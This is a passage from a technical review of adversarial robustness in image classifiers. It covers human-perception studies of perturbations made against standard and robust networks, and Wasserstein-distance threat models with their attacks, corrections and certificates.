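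The results are compatible with the earlier pictures because the procedures differ. Salvatore and colleagues stop as soon as the probability reaches 90%, whereas Santurkar and colleagues continue for a fixed number of steps. A less robust network reaches 90% after a smaller change to the image, and random noise that has barely changed still looks like noise. The stopping rule explains some of the difference. But the 90% is still striking, since robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% to real test images that they classify correctly. Training against small changes to photographs evidently does little to control how a network responds to images very different from photographs.

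### Training norm and radius

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations and attacked them with the same large ℓ2 budget. In both cases, the perturbed images showed features of another class. But the perturbations used in training differed in size. On CIFAR-10, the radius was 0.314 in ℓ2 and 4/255 in ℓ∞, and changing all 3,072 coordinates by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.87. The ℓ∞ network therefore trained against perturbations up to nearly three times as long, so any difference between the perturbed images could come from either the norm or the size.

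Santurkar and colleagues report one clear failure with ℓ∞ training. Their ℓ2-trained classifier turned horses into zebras and back convincingly, but turning a zebra into a horse with an ℓ∞-trained classifier did not work as expected, because the classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky. They attribute this to the task, which was so simple that a classifier could rely on the background. The robust CLIP encoders, which produce recognisable pictures after ℓ∞ training, are also evidence against a general problem with that norm.

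There is still a theoretical reason to expect ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training to produce different gradients. For a small budget ε, the largest increase in the loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values under ℓ∞, and ε times its Euclidean length under ℓ2. The gradients (3, 0, 0) and (1.73, 1.73, 1.73) have the same length, but their sums are 3 and 5.2. ℓ2 training therefore penalises them equally, while ℓ∞ training penalises the second more. We would expect ℓ∞-trained networks to have sparser gradients, perhaps limited to the strongest edges, but testing this properly would require networks matched for accuracy and perturbation size.

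The training radius has a clearer effect, and even a small one helps. The "quasi-robust" classifiers in *MAGIC* (2022), trained at a low radius, already had structured gradients and remained highly accurate on ordinary images. Above that, the exact radius may matter little over some range. Santurkar and colleagues report almost the same results on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 1 as with 0.5. But the excessively robust classifiers of Srinivas and colleagues lost both their accuracy and their aligned gradients. Srinivas and colleagues therefore suggest that a classifier should be no more robust than the Bayes-optimal one. The usual benchmarks, however, do not distinguish insensitivity to unrealistic changes from insensitivity to real ones.

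## Can people recognise adversarial perturbations or be swayed by them?

Most of the evidence that perturbations against robust classifiers resemble the target class comes from researchers looking at their own pictures. Several groups have instead shown perturbations to other people. Some asked what the perturbation depicts, to test whether people recognise it, while others added it to a photograph and asked about the photograph, to test whether it influences their answers. A perturbation that nobody can recognise may still change someone's answer when they are nearly undecided.

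### Naming the pattern

Menn and colleagues suspected that perturbations contain recognisable shapes hidden by noise. If the noise differs from network to network, averaging over many networks should remove it. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, such as tree frog, ambulance and pizza. For each photograph they made ten copies per network, added slight random noise to each copy and attacked it, using 270 networks in all. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations:

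$$V(x) = \frac{1}{270 \times 10} \sum_{i=1}^{270} \sum_{j=1}^{10} V_i(x + \eta_{ij})$$

where *V*ᵢ is the perturbation against network *i* and η is the added noise. The attack behind the human test was untargeted and closely related to PGD. An earlier version of the work, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, gives its settings as 50 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, or about 5/255.

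Twelve people labelled each set of 50 averaged perturbations, choosing from 20 classes. They named the original class with 80.7% accuracy, excluding the best and worst score in each set, while guessing would give 5%. VGG-16, which was not used to make the perturbations, scored 56% on the same task, but only 5.5% on perturbations made against a single network. People did not label the single-network perturbations, so their accuracy can only be compared with guessing. VGG-16's low score suggests that people would have struggled with them too, but the network was also much worse than people at classifying the averaged perturbations.

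The participants named the original class because an untargeted attack mostly works by subtracting the original object, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. The averaged perturbation of a shark photograph contains a shark with light and dark reversed, and adding it lowers the contrast of the features that identify the shark. Menn and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by −1 for display, which reverses light and dark again.

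Targeted attacks more often show a generation effect, in which the perturbation adds features of another class. With tiger as the target, the averaged perturbation made a Siamese cat's fur more orange and strengthened its stripes. With cock as the target, it enlarged a hen's crest. The effect is visible in these examples because the two classes in each pair are similar. There are many ways to make a car look like a snake, so different networks make different changes, which cancel in the average. The 80.7% figure therefore applies only to masking.

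To find out which part of a perturbation causes the most errors, Menn and colleagues split each one along the outline of the object and set every remaining value to +0.02 or −0.02. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly. The part inside the outline reduced this to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, while the background part reduced it only to between 61% and 69%, although the background covered more of the image. The part inside the outline clearly causes more errors, but it includes everything there, recognisable or not, so the test doesn't show that the shapes people recognise fool the networks.

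### What averaging keeps

An average over 270 networks could misrepresent the perturbations that went into it. Suppose each network's perturbation is the sum of a pattern that all the networks share and a private part that varies at random and is ten times as long. The shared pattern then makes up about 1% of the squared length of any one perturbation. Averaging leaves the shared pattern unchanged but shrinks the private part by a factor of √270, or about 16, so the shared pattern makes up 73% of the average's squared length. A frog that dominates the average was present in the individual perturbations, but it may have been a very small part of each.

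Menn and colleagues argue that averaging preserves the essence of the perturbations, because the averages still fool networks. Averaged perturbations reduced accuracy on the four test networks to 13.2%, compared with 63.3% for perturbations made against one network. Before this test, however, the researchers again set every value to +0.02 or −0.02 according to its sign, which amplified whatever survived the averaging to the full budget. The result shows that the shared pattern makes a powerful attack once amplified, but it doesn't show whether that pattern was responsible for fooling each network originally. One could check by removing the average from a single network's perturbation and seeing whether the rest still fools that network.

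There is good evidence of a shared pattern. For the same photograph, perturbations made with different attack algorithms had cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.31 inside the object's outline when they came from one network, and 0.43 to 0.64 when averaged across networks. The shapes also appeared, more faintly, when Menn and colleagues added no noise and averaged only one perturbation per network.

### Guessing the machine's answer

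Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested recognition by asking people to guess what label a machine had given to an image. They recruited 1,800 people online across eight experiments and left each image on the screen until the person answered. Most of the experiments used "fooling images", which an evolutionary algorithm builds from scratch until a network confidently assigns them to a class. Because these images have no original photograph, they have no perturbation budget. Three experiments instead used handwritten digits with some pixels changed, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a new surface texture.

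The paper mostly reports the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as average agreement:

| Images | Choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random wrong label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
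| Fooling images, machine's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, all labels | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. A participant who guesses matches the machine on one image out of 48 on average, so two matches are enough to count as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that the same scoring would put 45% of blindfolded participants above chance. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the machine on half the images.

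Agreement was still above chance in every row, but the two groups disagree about why. Dujmović and colleagues argue that people use superficial features to rule out labels. For example, a network classified an image containing a glowing orange curve as a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy choice when the alternatives are random, but less so when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such images, with 100 people in each condition, agreement was 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were labels that also resembled the image. Guessing would give 25% in both conditions. The experimenters picked the similar labels by eye, which lowers agreement just as random alternatives raise it. But the network chose "volcano" with over 99% confidence from 1,000 classes that included the similar labels, so it was evidently using something that people were not.

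The same paper tested static-like images made with a standard attack on one of two networks. People who had to pick which of three images matched a class did no better than chance. The paper also tested images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People given lookalike alternatives agreed with the networks slightly less often than expected by chance. This suggests that people cannot always see what many networks share, even though averaging over networks produced recognisable sharks and frogs.

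Fooling images are only indirect evidence about small perturbations of photographs. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in a picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon, even with only two labels to choose from. They think this may reflect the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in how people and networks classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make errors after changes that people can easily see, such as altered colours or an unusual pose.

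### Small effects from ordinary attacks

A perturbation's influence on people's judgement is easier to detect when the task is hard. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore showed each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns. Their 38 participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10 and large enough to be visible. They made each perturbation against ten networks at once, and in front of each network they put a layer that blurs the image towards its edges, roughly as the eye does.

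Any visible noise might cause errors, so the researchers compared each perturbation with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping preserves its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the photograph. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They found that people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the unflipped version (95% confidence interval).

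People might make more errors because a perturbation aligned with a dog obscures the parts that distinguish the dog from a cat, even if they see nothing of a cat in the image. Veerabadran and colleagues took this possibility seriously because 50 people still made somewhat more errors on the unflipped version (13.5% against 8.9%) when they had unlimited time. Brief viewing could not have caused those errors.

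Their main experiments avoid the problem by having people compare two perturbed versions of the same photograph, with no time limit and much smaller ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. In one of them, 389 people saw, for example, a photograph perturbed towards "cat" next to the same photograph perturbed towards "truck". They judged which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Someone who just preferred the sharper or cleaner image would choose the same version both times and score 50%. Over all budgets, people chose the version that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

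At the smallest budget the figure was 52%, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. If the perturbation determines the answer on some trials and the rest are random guesses, these figures mean that it determines 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's. Participants also made few errors when classifying single images at 16/255. People therefore pick up some information from the perturbations, but almost never enough to change what they think a photograph shows.

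Veerabadran and colleagues made their perturbations against six networks together and required them to work after random rotation, resizing and shifting. Elsayed and colleagues had pointed out that perturbations sometimes look more meaningful when they must work against more networks and from more viewpoints. So a typical perturbation against one standard network may well influence people less.

The effect on people also depends on the type of network attacked. In a further experiment with 396 people and a budget of 16/255, participants tended to judge that images perturbed against transformers looked more like the target class than images perturbed against convolutional networks. The perturbations made against transformers contained more edges, and people slightly favoured the version with stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16).

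### Large effects from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared standard and robust networks. They attacked four versions of a ResNet-50, using ℓ2 budgets mostly up to 30. One version was standard, and the other three were adversarially trained at ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories, so random guessing would be correct about 11% of the time.

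At a budget of 30, untargeted perturbations against the robust network trained at radius 3 made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. Targeted perturbations made them report the attacker's chosen category 60% of the time. Perturbations of the same size against the standard network had almost no effect. Blending in a photograph of the target class within the same budget did not work either, so perturbations made using a robust network are unusually efficient at altering what people see. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

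Comparing the budgets with those of the earlier experiments requires a common scale, such as the root mean square change per coordinate. An ℓ∞ budget caps this change directly, and an ℓ2 budget of 30 on a 224 by 224 colour image allows a change of about 20/255.

| Experiment | Perturbations made against | Largest root mean square change | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten networks, not robust | 32/255 | 4 to 9 points more errors |
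| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | Six networks | 2/255 | Target favoured on 52% of trials (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One standard network | 20/255 | Almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One robust network | 20/255 | Target reported on 60% of trials (chance 11%) |

The tasks differ too much for an exact ranking, but whether a perturbation sways people evidently depends on more than its size. The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how the network was trained.

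It is debatable whether the perturbations in the last row are still adversarial, since people mostly report the target class too. The budget is ten times the training radius, in the range where robust networks' perturbations visibly turn one class into another. But it is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of length 30 leaves people's answers largely unchanged. Gaziv and colleagues conclude that human perception is much less stable around ordinary photographs than researchers had assumed.

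People were still harder to sway than networks, needing perturbations about twice as large as those that had the same effect on a second robust network, trained in the same way from different starting weights. More robust training did not steadily close the gap. Perturbations made against the network trained at radius 3 affected people more than those made against the network trained at radius 1, but untargeted perturbations had less effect when made against the network trained at radius 10 than against the one trained at radius 3.

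Giving people nine fixed options also makes the results look somewhat stronger than they are. When the attack started from random pixels instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, although the pictures for some classes were often unconvincing. An image can look more like a crab than like any of eight other animals without looking much like a crab. This helps to reconcile the 70% with the results of Salvatore and colleagues, who obtained mostly unrecognisable images from noise and did not present them with a list of labels.

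### Perturbing models of the brain

Neuroscientists use the internal activations of image networks to predict how parts of the brain respond to pictures. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, ran adversarial attacks on such predictions. They used brain scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs and focused on three regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. For each network, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain's response from the network's activations.

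Models built on standard and robust networks predicted the scans about equally well. But a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 5, which a pilot test suggested people could not detect, greatly changed the predictions of the standard models and transferred poorly between them. When the researchers increased the budget until every model's prediction changed by the same amount, perturbations from robust models became recognisable. Those that raised the predicted response of the face region made images more face-like, and those for the scene region turned people into background.

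Standard models reached the same change in prediction with far smaller perturbations, which left little room for visible changes in their images. The comparison shows that robust models are less fragile, but it is weaker evidence on whether standard models would produce readable changes with perturbations of equal size. The readable images are also only predictions, since nobody had their brain scanned while looking at them. Experiments on monkeys provide more direct evidence. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as showing that images optimised on robust networks can steer activity in the visual cortex, and do so better than images from standard networks.

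### Images on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues nonetheless doubt that robust networks divide images into categories as people do. They took four highly robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, and searched for images that one classifier confidently puts in class *A* and another in class *B*:

$$\min_{u} \; -\log f(A \mid x(u)) - \log g(B \mid x(u))$$

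Here *f* and *g* are the two classifiers' probabilities, and *x*(*u*) is the picture that an image generator produces from the input *u*. Searching through the generator's inputs rather than pixels keeps the results looking like objects. The method uses no original photograph or distance budget. The search covered eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship, and produced 1,008 images.

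Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 of the images, choosing between *A* and *B* with no time limit. On images designed to make one classifier disagree with another, the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The majority choice of the other participants matched 85% to 87% of the time. Even when all ten people who judged an image agreed, the classifiers matched their choice only about 50% of the time.

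None of the four classifiers stood out in how often it matched people's answers. One that shared people's category boundaries would have matched them about 86% of the time and lowered the scores of the classifiers it was paired with well below 50%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with a simulation that their method would have detected this. The average of the four scores is not very informative, because the two classifiers in each pair always give opposite answers. Each human answer therefore matches exactly one of them, which almost forces the average to be 50%.

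They also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in producing the images, so nothing forced their scores towards 50%. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap is substantial, but the images were selected because robust classifiers disagree about them, and the gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

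This seems to conflict with the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, in which targeted perturbations succeeded 60% of the time. Reznik and colleagues explain that robust training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, called the training radius, and that their own images lie outside it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the perturbations that swayed people also went ten times beyond the training radius.

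What each search rewards seems more important. Suppose a classifier's evidence for "lion" over "race car" is *h* + *a*, where *h* is the evidence people would use and *a* is peculiar to that classifier. For a second classifier it is *h* + *b*. An attack on the first classifier alone can succeed by raising *h*, which also sways people. A search for disagreement tries to raise the first total and lower the second, so it increases

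$$(h + a) - (h + b) = a - b$$

and *h* cancels. The search then has no reason to move people's judgement either way, and the two classifiers should each match it about half the time, however much they have in common with people. A third classifier still uses *h*, so it should do better than chance, as the 17 others did. This is a simplification, but it shows how robust classifiers can share many features with people and still put their boundaries in different places.

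The training norm may also contribute to the mismatch. Gaziv and colleagues got their strong effects from ℓ2-trained networks and found that targeted perturbations from ℓ∞-trained ones influenced people significantly less. Reznik and colleagues chose only classifiers built to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Repeating the search for disagreements using ℓ2-trained networks would show how much of the mismatch is due to the norm.

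Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between robust accuracy and agreement with people among the 17 additional classifiers. With so few classifiers, all near the top of the same leaderboard, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. Still, these results give no sign that a classifier with a better score on the usual ℓ∞ benchmark sees categories more as people do.

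## What changes when the attacker pays for moving pixel intensity?

ℓp norms ignore where pixels are. If someone shuffles the pixels of two images in the same way, every ℓp distance between the images stays the same, although neither image is recognisable any more. Optimal transport gives a distance that does depend on position. It is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the least cost, where the cost depends on how much has to move and how far. This least cost is a Wasserstein distance.

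Researchers use optimal transport at three levels. Some move pixel intensity within a single image, which is the threat model for most of this section. Others transport one class of data onto another, for example to explain a classifier's decisions. Still others move the whole data distribution, treating each image as a single point.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, take the last approach. They let the attacker shift the data distribution by a limited Wasserstein distance. For training, they replace the limit with a price γ, so the attacker moves each image *x*₀ to the point that solves

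$$\max_{x} \; L(x, y) - \gamma \, c(x, x_0)$$

where *c* is usually a squared distance. For a small change and a squared ℓ2 distance, the solution is to add *g*/(2γ), where *g* is the input gradient. This has the same shape as an ordinary ℓ2 step but is longer for images with steeper gradients.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives a general rule for small budgets. If the limit applies to the largest change to any image, the attack is the ordinary one, with the same budget for every image. If it applies to the root mean square change, each image is changed in proportion to the size of its gradient. For example, if two images have gradients of length 3 and 1 and the budget is 1, their perturbations have lengths 1.34 and 0.45. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that the attacker can also skip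 images that would need a very large change and use the budget on more vulnerable ones. The distributional limit therefore affects how much each image changes, but what the perturbation looks like still depends on the norm used to measure each change.

### The distance between two images

Wong and colleagues apply optimal transport to the pixels themselves. They first divide each image by its total brightness, so that its pixel values sum to 1. A transport plan Π lists the amount Π_ij that moves from pixel *i* to pixel *j*, including the amount Π_ii that stays where it is. A cost matrix *C* gives the price *C*_ij of moving one unit from *i* to *j*, which in their experiments is the straight-line distance in pixels. The image Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

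$$d_W(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j$$

Under the first constraint, the intensity that leaves pixel *i* plus the intensity that stays there equals the pixel's original value. Under the second, the intensity that arrives at pixel *j* plus the intensity that stays there equals its new value. In colour images, intensity moves only within its own channel (red, green or blue).

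In a row of 101 pixels, all the intensity, a total of 1, is on the first pixel. One attacker moves all of it to the next pixel, which costs 1 × 1 = 1. Another spreads a fifth of it evenly over the other 100 pixels, so each receives 0.002. That fifth travels 50.5 pixels on average, which costs 0.2 × 50.5 = 10.1.

| Change | Wasserstein | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything by one pixel | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
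| Spread a fifth over the other 100 pixels | 10.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

The shift is by far the smaller of the two changes in Wasserstein distance, but it is by far the larger in all three norms. This is the main argument for the threat model, because people barely notice a one-pixel shift.

The argument applies less well to small budgets. Shifting a whole image by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1, provided that nothing falls off the edge. With a radius of 0.1, an attacker can move only 10% of the intensity by one pixel, or 5% by two. Any intensity that moves travels at least one pixel, so the ℓ1 distance between the two normalised images is at most twice their Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) also uses this bound. An attack within a radius of 0.005 can therefore rearrange a little of the intensity, changing the normalised image by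 at most 0.01 in ℓ1, but it can't shift the whole picture.

### How the first attack worked

Wong and colleagues used projected gradient descent, with steps that follow the sign of the gradient. The projection is the difficult part. It has to find the image *z* closest to the current image *w* that some transport plan within the budget can produce from the original *x*, whereas under an ℓ∞ budget it only clips each pixel. A plan for one channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, about a million, and the attack must project again after every step.

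To make this faster, they added an entropy term to the problem:

$$\min_{z, \, \Pi \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{2} \| w - z \|_2^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} \log \Pi_{ij}$$

subject to the same two constraints, with *z* in place of *x*′, and a total cost of at most ε. The entropy term favours plans that spread intensity evenly, and a larger λ weakens it. With this term, the solution has a simple form:

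$$\Pi_{ij} = e^{\alpha_i} \, e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1} \, e^{\beta_j}, \qquad z_j = w_j - \frac{\beta_j}{\lambda}$$

Instead of a million entries, the algorithm needs one α and one β per pixel, plus a single number ψ, which acts as a price on distance. It repeats three updates:

1. Rescale the rows of the plan so that the amounts from each pixel add up to its original intensity. This sets α_i to log *x*_i − log Σ_j exp(β_j − ψ*C*_ij − 1).
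2. Rescale the columns so that the amounts arriving at each pixel add up to *z*_j. Because *z*_j also depends on β_j, this step uses the Lambert function, the inverse of *ue*^*u*.
3. Raise or lower ψ to bring the plan's cost closer to the budget.

The Sinkhorn iteration, a standard method for approximating Wasserstein distances, rescales rows and columns in turn. Wong and colleagues changed the column update and added an update for ψ. If ψ is 2 and the β values are equal, each of a pixel's four nearest neighbours receives e⁻², or 13.5%, of the amount the pixel keeps. Some intensity leaks to neighbouring pixels whether or not the move helps to fool the classifier, and this affects how the perturbations look.

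The attack lets each pixel send intensity only within a 5-by-5 window around it. This leaves 25 possible destinations per pixel and makes the computing time proportional to the number of pixels rather than its square. The attack is then fast enough for adversarial training, but it cannot move intensity more than two pixels horizontally or vertically.

On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.1, they measured:

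| Classifier | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.7% | 3% |
| Certified against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 | 66% | 61% |
| Adversarially trained against this attack | 80.7% | 76% |

Attacks with a radius of 0.01 fooled the standard classifier on a quarter of the images. Fooling the MNIST classifier took larger changes, and attacks with a radius of 0.5 succeeded about half the time. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification, which often defeats ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, helped only slightly.

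### Certificates that follow the flow

Stronger attacks might succeed where the tested ones failed, and Wong and colleagues could not extend existing certificates to their threat model. Many certificates calculate the range of values each pixel can take, then carry these ranges through the network layer by layer. The starting ranges are narrow and exact under an ℓ∞ budget but too wide to be useful under a Wasserstein budget. Suppose a digit consists of 100 fully bright pixels, each with 1% of the total intensity. The attacker can empty any one pixel at the digit's edge into a dark neighbour with a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, or any one further in with slightly more. Even a small budget therefore makes each pixel's range run from dark to fully bright. The calculation then has to allow for all 100 pixels being dark at once, even though the attacker's budget is far too small for that.

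Levine and Feizi avoided this problem by breaking every move into steps between adjacent pixels and recording the net flow across each boundary. If distance is the number of steps along rows and columns, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest ℓ1 norm of any set of flows that turns one image into the other. In the row of 101 pixels, moving all the intensity by one pixel is a single flow of 1. Spreading a fifth of the intensity requires a flow of 0.2 across the first boundary, 0.198 across the second and so on down to 0.002, and these flows again add up to 10.1.

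Levine and Feizi can therefore use randomised smoothing, adding the noise to the flows instead of the pixels. If at least a share *p* of the noisy copies receive the same answer, that answer cannot change within a radius of

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{4} \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the formula already allows for straight-line distances. With σ = 0.01 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.0115.

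Noise on flows damages an image less than noise on pixels. A flow between two pixels inside a patch doesn't change the patch's total brightness, so only flows across its border add noise to the total. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, the variance of that noise is 100σ² with independent pixel noise and 40σ² with flow noise. On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise.

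These radii are small. On CIFAR-10 the best median radius was 0.00022, about 450 times smaller than the radius of 0.1 used in the attack experiments. Levine and Feizi found that on MNIST their classifier withstood attacks about a hundred times larger than those the certificates covered. But they measured this with Wong and colleagues' attack, which later proved weak, so part of the gap is probably due to the weak attack rather than to cautious certificates.

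*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) uses flows to get certificates without noise. An image depends linearly on its flows, so the first layer of a network can be rewritten to take flows as input. The weight that a first-layer unit gives to a flow is then the difference between its weights on the two adjacent pixels the flow runs between. A flow budget of ε can change the unit's input by at most ε times the largest such difference. This limit shrinks with the budget, unlike the pixel ranges that made the earlier certificates fail, and existing ℓ1 certification methods can be applied from that point on.

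For a three-layer MNIST network, the certified radii were about four times as large as those from smoothing, at a similar accuracy of around 98%. This advantage may not hold for larger networks, because this kind of certificate gets much worse with depth, whereas smoothing treats the network as a black box. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) found that smoothing had limited success as a defence for time series too, both in the share of inputs certified and in accuracy under attack.

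### Correcting the threat model

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, noticed that the definition behind the original Wasserstein attack ignores total brightness, because it normalises images before comparing them. Dividing every pixel by 30 therefore leaves an image at a Wasserstein distance of 0 from the original. When they dimmed the MNIST test images in this way, the adversarially trained classifier of Wong and colleagues misclassified 86% of them. The original attack had kept total brightness fixed in practice, but the definition did not require it, so Hu and colleagues added the requirement.

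The original attack also mishandled the range of pixel values. Moving intensity into a bright pixel can push its value above 1, and the attack cut off the excess. This removes intensity from the image, so the result may lie outside the set allowed by the Wasserstein budget. Clipping is harmless under an ℓ∞ budget because it brings a pixel closer to its original value. The error rarely mattered in the original attack, which often used less than half its budget. With stronger attacks, Hu and colleagues found that clipping left images over budget by 50% on average, and sometimes by more than 200%. They therefore added a cap on every pixel to the projection itself.

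They also replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself and took larger steps. At a radius of about 0.13 on MNIST, the adversarially trained classifier had 94% accuracy under the original attack and 39% under theirs. Larger steps alone reduced accuracy only to 88%, so most of the drop came from using the size of the gradient as well as its sign.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced much of the earlier method's weakness to its entropy term. They took two random distributions at a distance of 0.797 and projected the first onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the second. An exact projection ends on the boundary, at 0.5, but the earlier method ended between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the strength of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the first distribution was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the method still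 pulled it in to between 0.36 and 0.56. In an attack, each projection therefore undoes part of the progress of the previous step.

Two alternative attacks search over transport plans instead of images, which makes the constraints simple enough to handle by searching for a single penalty weight on distance. One attack projects the plan exactly onto the set of allowed plans. The other uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which finds the best plan within the transport limit for a linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way towards that plan. It keeps a very small entropy term for numerical stability. A final step brings any pixel above 1 back into range without exceeding the transport limit.

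The table shows accuracy at a radius of 0.005, a twentieth of the one Wong and colleagues had used for their main CIFAR-10 results:

| Classifier | Ordinary images | Original attack | Stronger of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.8% | 65.6% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against the original attack | 81.7% | 81.0% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against the Frank–Wolfe attack | 82.6% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
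| ImageNet, standard | 72.0% | 38.1% | 7.0% |

For the original attack, Wu and colleagues used the weakest entropy term that did not cause numerical errors. With the original paper's setting, the standard CIFAR-10 classifier kept 85.7% accuracy under the attack. The ImageNet results, the first for this threat model, cover only 100 images.

The second row shows that the 76% accuracy Wong and colleagues reported after adversarial training was much too high. Their classifier had mostly learned to resist one weak attack, and a stronger attack makes it misclassify more than half the images at a twentieth of the radius. The 61% for the ℓ∞-certified classifier came from the same weak attack, so it may also be much too high.

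The German AI organisation appliedAI compared the stronger attacks on ten ImageNet classes. The Frank–Wolfe attack fooled the classifier much more often than the attack of Hu and colleagues, but took about three times as long per batch. Wegel and colleagues traded strength for speed by running gradient descent directly on flows. In early tests, their attack was about 160 times faster than the original one but needed perturbations about 1.2 times as large.

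### Which moves raise the loss most?

The corrections also changed what the perturbations look like. To see why, suppose again that the loss is linear. Moving one unit of intensity from pixel *i* to pixel *j* changes the loss by *g*_j − *g*_i and costs *C*_ij, so the attacker does best with the moves that have the largest value of

$$\frac{g_j - g_i}{C_{ij}}$$

Spreading the change over many pixels gains the attacker nothing, as under an ℓ1 budget. The attacker makes the best move until the source pixel has no intensity left or the destination pixel reaches its maximum, then goes on to the next best. This resemblance follows from Levine and Feizi's result that the Wasserstein distance is an ℓ1 norm on flows. The perturbation should again consist of isolated dots, but in pairs, one darker and one brighter.

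The ratio also favours fine detail. If the gradient alternates along a row, as in (3, −3, 3, −3), moving a unit of intensity by one pixel can raise the loss by 6. If it slopes smoothly, as in (3, 2, 1, 0), the same move raises the loss by only 1. For an ℓ2 attacker, the first gradient is only about 1.6 times as useful as the second. So although the Wasserstein distance accounts for an image's layout, it assigns especially small distances to pixel-scale changes. That may be why attacks within such tiny radii succeed against standard classifiers, whose gradients often change sign from one pixel to the next.

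As this argument predicts, Wu and colleagues found that their accurate attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet produced very sparse perturbations. These moved only a few pixels and did not trace the shapes in the images.

This contradicts Wong and colleagues' main claim about appearance. They had found that their perturbations have a structure that reflects the image's content, whereas ℓ∞ perturbations also change the background. Wu and colleagues attribute that structure to the entropy term. They reproduced the shapes by gradually strengthening that term in their own attack.

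The mechanism is simple. A strong entropy term makes each pixel share its intensity evenly with its neighbours. Take a row with values (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and let every pixel send a small share *t* to the pixel on each side. In the bright region, each pixel loses as much as it receives. At the boundary, the last bright pixel sends *t* to the first dark one and gets nothing back. Apart from the ends of the row, the perturbation is

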